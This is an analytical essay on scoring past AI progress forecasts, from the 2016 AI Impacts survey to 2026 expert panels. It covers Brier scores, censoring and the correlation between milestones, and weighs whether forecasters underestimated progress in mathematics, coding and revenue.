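Sometimes milestones join a list at different times, so the tracker has watched some for longer than others. A Kaplan–Meier estimate deals with this. Medical researchers use it to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the method with cancer data. Let n be the number of milestones still open and under observation just before a waiting time t, and d the number that AI reaches at that time. The share still open is then

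S(t) = S(previous t) × (1 − d/n)

starting from S(0) = 1. Suppose a list had six milestones four years ago and gained four more a year ago. AI reached one of the newer ones after six months, and two of the older ones after two and three years:

| Waiting time | Open and observed | Reached | Estimated share still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 years | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
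| 3 years | 5 | 1 | 0.60 |

The three newer milestones that are still open leave the calculation after one year because they have been tracked for only that long. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that AI reaches 40% of such milestones within four years. Dividing the three reached by all ten would give 30%, but that treats the newer milestones as if they had been open for four years. If all ten had joined the list at the same time, the Kaplan–Meier estimate would equal the simple fraction, so a survey with one starting date doesn't need this method.

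The method assumes that a milestone that drops out of observation is as likely to be reached later as one that remains. This is often false for AI. If a tracker adds harder milestones after AI reaches the easy ones, AI is less likely to reach the new ones within four years than it was to reach the old ones. The estimate also pools waiting times from different years, so it assumes that their distribution doesn't change over time.

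Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applied a Kaplan–Meier estimate to conjectures listed on Wikipedia, using data updated in 2020. A curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted well, though she warned that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 0.3 of 100 open conjectures in six months, about a hundredth of the 32 djbinder counted on a different list in 2026. The Kaplan–Meier estimate corrected for conjectures that were still open in 2020, but it could not predict a change in the rate.

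### The 2016 survey after five and a half years

The best-known scoring of AI milestone forecasts uses the same cutoff date for every milestone. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, compared the median answers with what AI could do by February 2023.

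February 2023 was about six and a half years after the survey, but he scored the forecasts at five and a half years. In the survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI labs could choose to do it and succeed in less than a year. He therefore treated a task that AI had publicly done by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier.

To get the expected count, he estimated a probability for each task by eye and added them up:

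4 × 0.05 + 14 × 0.15 + 6 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.90 = 9.35

He judged that AI had reached 10, a count gap of 0.65. If the tasks were independent, the standard deviation would be about 2.2, so the result was well within the range of chance. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the standard deviation would be nearly 7, and even a count of 4 or 15 would have been unsurprising.

His calibration table also looks reasonable:

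| Forecast chance by 5.5 years | Tasks | Reached | Share reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Only one task, winning at poker, was given a probability of 90% or more. The next group down has seven tasks, too few to distinguish a true rate of 43% from one of 60% or 70%.

### Errors that cancel out in the total

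The researchers were about right on how many tasks AI would reach but much less accurate on which ones. The median date had passed for eight tasks, and AI had reached only four of them. The four late tasks were beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry. AI had also reached six of the 24 tasks whose median date was still to come. These were writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech, answering two kinds of open-ended question, explaining moves in a game, and recreating a filmed scene from another angle.

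Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. A rough calculation shows how large the difference was. Drawing straight lines between each task's 10%, 50% and 90% dates gives a probability at five and a half years, and the probabilities can then be added up by field:

| Field | Tasks | Expected | Reached | Count gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
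| Games and robotics | 10 | 4.1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| Everything else | 22 | 5.1 | 9 | +3.9 |
| All tasks | 32 | 9.2 | 10 | +0.8 |

If the tasks are independent, each field's gap is more than two standard deviations. Grouping tasks after seeing the results exaggerates such contrasts, but this one is large enough to take seriously. A tracker who had used the list to forecast both robotics and writing would have been wrong in opposite directions.

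Part of the shortfall in games may come from the grading, because Levermore could count only results that somebody had achieved and published. A lab might have been able to master Angry Birds within a year but had no reason to try.

### Stretching and shuffling the dates

Levermore gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. He rounded each probability down to the nearest of the three the survey asked about, or up to 10% if it was below 10%. Of the 6.8 penalty points across 32 tasks, 4.86 came from the six tasks that AI had achieved despite a rounded probability of 10%.

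To test whether the researchers had the overall speed right, he multiplied or divided all their dates by 1.2 and by 1.5 and scored them again. The table compares his results with scores and expected counts that use the straight-line probabilities instead of rounded ones:

| Dates | Levermore's Brier score | Brier score without rounding | Expected count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.23 | 4.9 |
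| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.22 | 6.9 |
| As forecast | 0.21 | 0.22 | 9.2 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.22 | 11.8 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 | 15.1 |

He gives both 0.26 and 0.27 for the latest dates. In his version, the original forecasts clearly beat all four alternatives, but without rounding, shifting the dates by a factor of 1.2 in either direction makes almost no difference. The results differ because rounding turns small changes in date into large changes in probability. For example, the median date for learning to sort long lists was five years. Stretching it to six lowers the rounded probability from 50% to 10%, but the straight-line probability only from 54% to 42%.

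The expected counts are stronger evidence on overall speed. AI reached 10 tasks and, if the tasks are independent, that is more than two standard deviations from the 4.9 or 15.1 expected with the most extreme shifts. So the survey's dates were probably not off by a common factor of 1.5, but the data can't rule out a factor of 1.2.

A second test shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, so that laundry might get the dates for poker. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the original 0.21, and Levermore took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first.

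However, that was a single random shuffle, and an unlucky one. With his rounded probabilities, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine would score 0.21 or better. A forecaster who gave every task the same 29% chance, the average of Levermore's weights, would also have scored about 0.22. On this evidence, the researchers' knowledge of individual tasks added almost nothing to their knowledge of the average. One reason may be that their answers were coarse, since 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away.

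### How much depends on single judgments

The first version of Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. Within days he changed two rulings in response to comments, deciding that AI had not beaten the very best StarCraft players and that it could explain its moves in a game. The number of tasks he counted as achieved therefore stayed at 10.

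The change from 0.19 to 0.21 came entirely from the ruling on explaining moves. The rounded forecast for that task was 10%, so the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81. The forecast for StarCraft was 50%, so its penalty is 0.25 whichever way the ruling goes. Rulings therefore need the most care when the forecast is confident.

Another close case was writing a high-school history essay that would get high marks, which Levermore ruled AI had not achieved by February 2023. The opposite ruling would have made the count 11 and the Brier score 0.24. Depending on these two rulings, the score can range from 0.19 to 0.24. Making the original forecast dates 1.2 times sooner changes the score by less than that. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks reached was 7 to 15.

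The medians are also uncertain because each is based on about 22 answers at most. The survey had 352 respondents, each of whom saw four of the 32 tasks, and only half of the respondents gave dates.

### Alexander's scoring in Asterisk

Alexander scored the same survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* (Asterisk, June 2023) by comparing the year AI reached each task with the median forecast. He counted 11 tasks as reached, the ten Levermore counted plus the essay task. He concluded that six forecasts had been too late and six too early, with no consistent bias, but the dates in his table show at least seven tasks running later than forecast.

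This comparison has the censoring problem that a common scoring date avoids. All six tasks that beat their forecasts had a median date of 2026. Nine other tasks with the same median date were still open and could not count as late until 2026. If AI had reached none of the nine by then, the tally would have become six early and at least sixteen late. If it had reached all nine by the end of 2025, the tally would have been fifteen early and at least seven late. The rough balance in 2023 therefore depended partly on when he made the comparison.

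Alexander also reports that the researchers were wrong only once at 90% confidence, on Angry Birds. But by June 2023 the 90% date had passed for only three tasks, so this was one miss in three. His most striking example is the high-school essay. The median answer for it was 2023, the year he judged that AI managed it. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the same survey, gives 2026 because it averages the respondents' fitted curves. Respondents who gave probabilities instead of dates put the chance that AI would manage it by 2026 at only 25%.

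He was much less impressed after comparing these forecasts with the 2022 repeat of the survey, in which researchers predicted that some tasks AI had already done were still several years away.

### The ten-year mark

The other half of the 2016 respondents gave the probability that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Levermore could not score those answers in 2023, but the ten-year forecasts reached their deadline in 2026. Nobody appears to have published scores for them yet.

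The median ten-year probabilities in AI Impacts' results add up to an expected 12.9 tasks achieved within ten years. Linear interpolation between the answers of respondents who gave dates implies about 18.4 by the same time. This difference of more than five milestones is the framing effect again.

Mathematics could have the largest effect on the new Brier score. The respondents gave only a 5% chance that within ten years AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest, and the same chance that it would routinely devise and prove publishable theorems. The Putnam task is probably feasible now, given AI's perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The second task is harder to judge, because many of AI's best-known proofs settle conjectures that people had posed. If AI has achieved both, these two tasks alone add 0.056 to the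 Brier score for the whole list.

Anyone scoring the survey at ten years also has to decide how to handle the extra year in Levermore's reading of "feasible". Under that reading, a task that AI first does in early 2027 was already feasible in early 2026, so scoring in December 2026 covers only the first nine and a half years. The safest plan is to publish the rulings now, mark the open tasks as provisional, and settle the list in mid-2027.

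## What the forecasting records of 2022 to 2026 show

Forecasters have made several large sets of AI predictions since 2022, and enough deadlines have passed to test Todd's conclusion that almost everyone expected too little progress. The records support that conclusion on mathematics and revenue, but much less on coding, and one large group of forecasters was about right on most benchmarks.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

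The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that later happened. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

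| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise at 9% doesn't discredit a forecaster, since about one in eleven such outcomes should happen. Four surprises are much more damaging, but how damaging depends on how closely they are linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But progress in the same language models drove all of them. If any AI good enough for Olympiad gold would also have reached the other three milestones, the chance of all four is the same as the chance of gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The results then favor the experts' forecasts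 by a factor of less than four, compared with about 65 if the surprises were independent.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups, 0.18 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. One reason may be that experts tended to expect faster technological progress, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

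Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The institute thinks this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend formula. A panel's forecast is therefore worth comparing with an extension of the current trend before using it as a schedule.

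### A crowd that expected fast progress

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Most of them found the survey through X or the site's newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of them had five years of it or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters put the chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

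The last column of this table shows how much of the change they expected had happened by the end of 2025:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of expected change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath | 2% or 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% or 104% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% or 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% or 56% |
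| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (annualized) | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | about 13% |

Where there are two starting values, the second includes OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was open. The median forecast was close on two questions, too low on three and too high on two. The forecasters were unusually bullish, but they expected only about half the revenue the companies reached.

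The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks because two errors largely cancelled. The median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after o3 was about 10% above it.

On Cybench, a test built from professional cybersecurity competitions, some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because they might suggest that a model was dangerous. Others relied on their sense that the test was hard instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. On SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was too high, some argued that companies train their models specifically to do well on the test. Companies did do this, but scores still rose less than these respondents expected.

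Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 usable ranges contained it. This is good calibration, although only about a third of respondents gave ranges and all 684 concern the same five results. For revenue, 58% of ranges contained the result, so respondents were overconfident, and their forecasts were also too low.

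Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with how large they thought the risks to humanity were. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of who is right about the 2040s.

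### Dates that moved earlier, and mathematics that came sooner still

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey of AI researchers in 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions in 2023. Its main forecasts are combined dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence and of the full automation of every occupation:

| Survey | Researchers | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation |
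| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then 13 years earlier in about 15 months. Grace and colleagues added four publication venues to the two they used in 2022, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions, so the larger sample doesn't explain the change. Neither milestone has arrived, so nobody can score these forecasts yet. The revisions show that researchers came to think their field's previous dates were too late, which is weaker evidence of an error than an outcome would be.

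The forecasts for narrower tasks changed less. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year. Grace and colleagues compared the dates for 18 tasks with those in the 2016 survey and found that 15 were later. Researchers had moved most of these dates later during years when, by Levermore's count, AI was reaching about as many milestones as respondents to the 2016 survey had expected.

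Some of the dates forecast in 2022 were wrong within months. Researchers expected all the tasks to become feasible in about 2025 or later, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs. Levermore judged that AI could do both by February 2023, about half a year after the survey closed. The survey's wording may partly explain these errors and the ones about tasks AI had already done, because asking when a task will become feasible suggests that it isn't feasible yet.

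The largest error was in mathematics. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In the 2024 survey, the median forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054. OpenAI released a solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026, 21 months after the 2024 survey and about 28 years before the median date.

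Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution with a version in Lean. Mathematicians led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version differs from the argument in the paper, but Hansen thinks it solves the problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November settled another Millennium Prize problem, so this forecast's outcome no longer depends on Navier–Stokes.

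The 2024 answers were also hard to reconcile. Researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but to need another 12 years to solve a famous mathematics problem. Different people answered the two questions, and the answers may have been combined in different ways, but neither difference is likely to explain the whole contradiction. Many respondents may have estimated each milestone without checking it against a general view of how fast AI was improving.

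AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses to take the 2024 survey, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The survey probably underrepresents the people most likely to have seen unreleased models, staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

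### The running record of an expert panel

Surveys a year or more apart can miss how quickly opinions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel the Forecasting Research Institute set up to collect monthly forecasts from experts and the public. LEAP launched in November 2025 with 339 experts and is due to run through 2028. The institute has commented on individual results but doesn't appear to have published an accuracy score for the whole panel yet.

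In the early results, forecasts were mostly too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts from November and December 2025 for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030 almost five years early.

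The "five years early" result is less precise than it sounds because it depends on very few problems. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the experts had expected about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The problem set also changes over time. Even so, a gap of three problems is a clear miss for a forecast covering all of 2026.

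LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about AI in science. According to Bazir, who summarized the results for a news site, the experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A straight line between those figures reaches 50% around 2038. That is 16 years earlier than the AI Impacts median, partly because the question also counted help from AI, but still about 12 years later than the Navier–Stokes solution. The survey closed on 15 September 2025, 51 weeks before that solution.

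Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the panel's forecasts from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. The forecasts place AI in 2040 on a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, while the public's barely moved.

Respondents to the same survey also forecast the 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median but below the other two. Even at the old seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have passed both within about six weeks.

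### Whether superforecasters were the slowest

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the groups that underestimated AI progress the most. For superforecasters, this fits 2022 better than 2026. In the tournament, they gave the four AI outcomes less than half the probability that experts did. By late 2025, superforecasters and experts on LEAP usually gave similar forecasts, and when they disagreed, experts expected more progress.

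Superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts in 2022, but by spring 2026 they expected faster progress on some questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. Superforecasters' skill at following events may have contributed to the change, although the 2026 panel did not necessarily include the same people who expected slower progress in 2022.

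The public is more consistently behind. Portfolio reports that it expected less progress than the experts on 71% of LEAP's forecasts.

### Todd's own forecasts

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts alongside everyone else's on 24 October 2026. He was more optimistic about AI progress than most of the panel, and says his formal forecasts were rushed:

| Question | Forecast | Position when Todd scored it |
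| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track |
| Work tasks done with AI, 2027 | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Open, possibly too high |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 | 7% chance | Solved in September 2026 |

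AI had passed his FrontierMath forecast by the end of 2025, a year early. He also forecast 97% for 2030. If both forecasts are for the end of the year, a straight line through their log-odds puts 94% at about April 2030, more than three and a half years after AI reached it.

The AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% on the same benchmark for the end of 2025. Todd made his forecast at least seven months after they did, yet he expected a lower score for a date a year later. He explains that he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, and AI then stayed on the faster trend. He also doubted that solving hard problems with known answers would lead so soon to original mathematics.

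### Forecasts that ran too fast

Company leaders erred in the other direction, predicting events too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that events they expected in six months took six to 18 months. He calls this only a little too optimistic, and one extra year is small beside a 28-year error. But taking 18 months instead of six is a pace ratio of 0.33, far below the ratio of roughly 0.75 for AI progress against *AI 2027* in July.

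AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 and judged four of them missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders and were due in 2025:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce.

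The fourth prediction was Geoffrey Hinton's older claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The only prediction that came true was that AI would reach Olympiad gold by 2025, which the superforecasters of 2022 had considered very unlikely.

The site is unsigned and chooses the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average, so four misses out of five are weak evidence about company leaders in general. The verdict on Altman also depends on what counts as an agent joining the workforce. As a counterexample, Todd cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who in July 2025 was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

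People without a company to promote have also overestimated the pace of progress. In May 2025, the analyst who later wrote up the AI Digest results for Epoch AI expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, but the result was 40.7%. He had given too much weight to o3's sudden jump, and had assumed that AI would solve problems roughly in order of their difficulty for humans.

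Some forecasts of fast progress are still unresolved. In February, the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could predict events better than its general community by April 2026 and better than its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by only 0.26 points per question that summer, a difference well within chance, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish AI agents from skilled human forecasters on another test. AI may surpass the professionals by mid-2027 or even slightly earlier, but a tie is not enough to confirm the forecast.

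### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd scored the forecasts in October, when many of them had deadlines at the end of 2026 or later, so his tally overrepresents milestones that arrived early. His forecast of 32% on FrontierMath already counts as too slow, but his forecast of $225 billion in revenue can't be counted as too fast until its deadline passes. The FrontierMath result won't change, because the best score will not fall below 32%.

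The 2022 tournament has the same problem with one of its four AI outcomes. Forecasters had to predict the year AI would win Olympiad gold, so the question could resolve in 2025 only because AI won. Leaving it out raises the average probability to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, which is still low given that the other three outcomes all happened.

The AI Digest survey is the best check because all its questions had the same deadline and the organizers reported every result. Three of the five misses were too slow and two were too fast, which is no evidence of a general bias. But the respondents were unusually optimistic about AI progress, so the survey shows only that this group avoided the error.

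The records also overlap heavily:

| Subject | Too slow | Close | Too fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | MATH, Olympiad gold, FrontierMath (Todd), Millennium Prize | FrontierMath (AI Digest) | FrontierMath (Epoch AI's analyst) |
| Coding and AI research | LiveCodeBench Pro, 80% time horizon | RE-Bench | SWE-bench Verified, AI writing 90% of code |
| Other tests | MMLU, QuALITY, Cybench, OSWorld | | |
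| Revenue | AI Digest, superforecasters for 2026 | | |
| Use and public attention | Share of work tasks done with AI | | Public concern, agents joining the workforce |

Four of the slow forecasts concern mathematics, and a single general improvement in reasoning could have made all four milestones arrive early. The coding tests are also closely related, and models from the same few companies set most of the records. The table's 13 slow entries may therefore amount to only four or five independent surprises. The forecasters are not fully independent either, since Todd is a member of the panel whose forecasts he compares with his own.

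Todd's claim is strongest for mathematics, where academic researchers, the expert panel and Todd himself all gave the Millennium Prize result a low chance of coming so soon. It is weakest for company leaders, who mostly expected faster progress than occurred, as he acknowledges. Coding lies in between, with some forecasts too early and others too late. Anyone building a schedule from these forecasts should correct them subject by subject, because moving every date earlier by the same amount would make the SWE-bench Verified forecast worse.

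### Benchmarks, revenue and the wider economy

Revenue forecasts were too low in every record that included them, but the errors look smaller in months than in dollars. The AI Digest survey's starting figure was out of date, and the three companies' true annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from there to $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, it passed the forecast of $16 billion around the start of August, five months early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total was already $100 billion in July, at least five months early.

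Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue by September 2026. It projected $38 billion for the largest company that month, but Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Anthropic had also passed the scenario's $55 billion figure for 2026 as a whole, so it was at least three months ahead of schedule if that figure refers to the end of the year.

The worst benchmark forecasts were off by years, but they looked much further ahead than the one-year revenue forecast, so the errors aren't directly comparable. Over the year that the AI Digest survey covered, respondents were further off on revenue than on benchmarks, since revenue rose by more than twice as much as they expected. One likely reason is that many of them assumed revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year. Even from the correct starting figure, that would give at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

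Fast revenue growth has not yet brought large changes to the economy as a whole. Most forecasters expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it helped with 5.7%. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. They deserve limited credit for this, because predicting no change was one of the simple formulas that individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat.

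The more informative economic forecasts have not yet resolved. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study in which 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public considered slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They expected moderate progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual GDP growth. Even with rapid progress, only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4% a year. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) puts more weight on the fastest scenarios, in which growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War while fewer people work.

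The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will also resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%.
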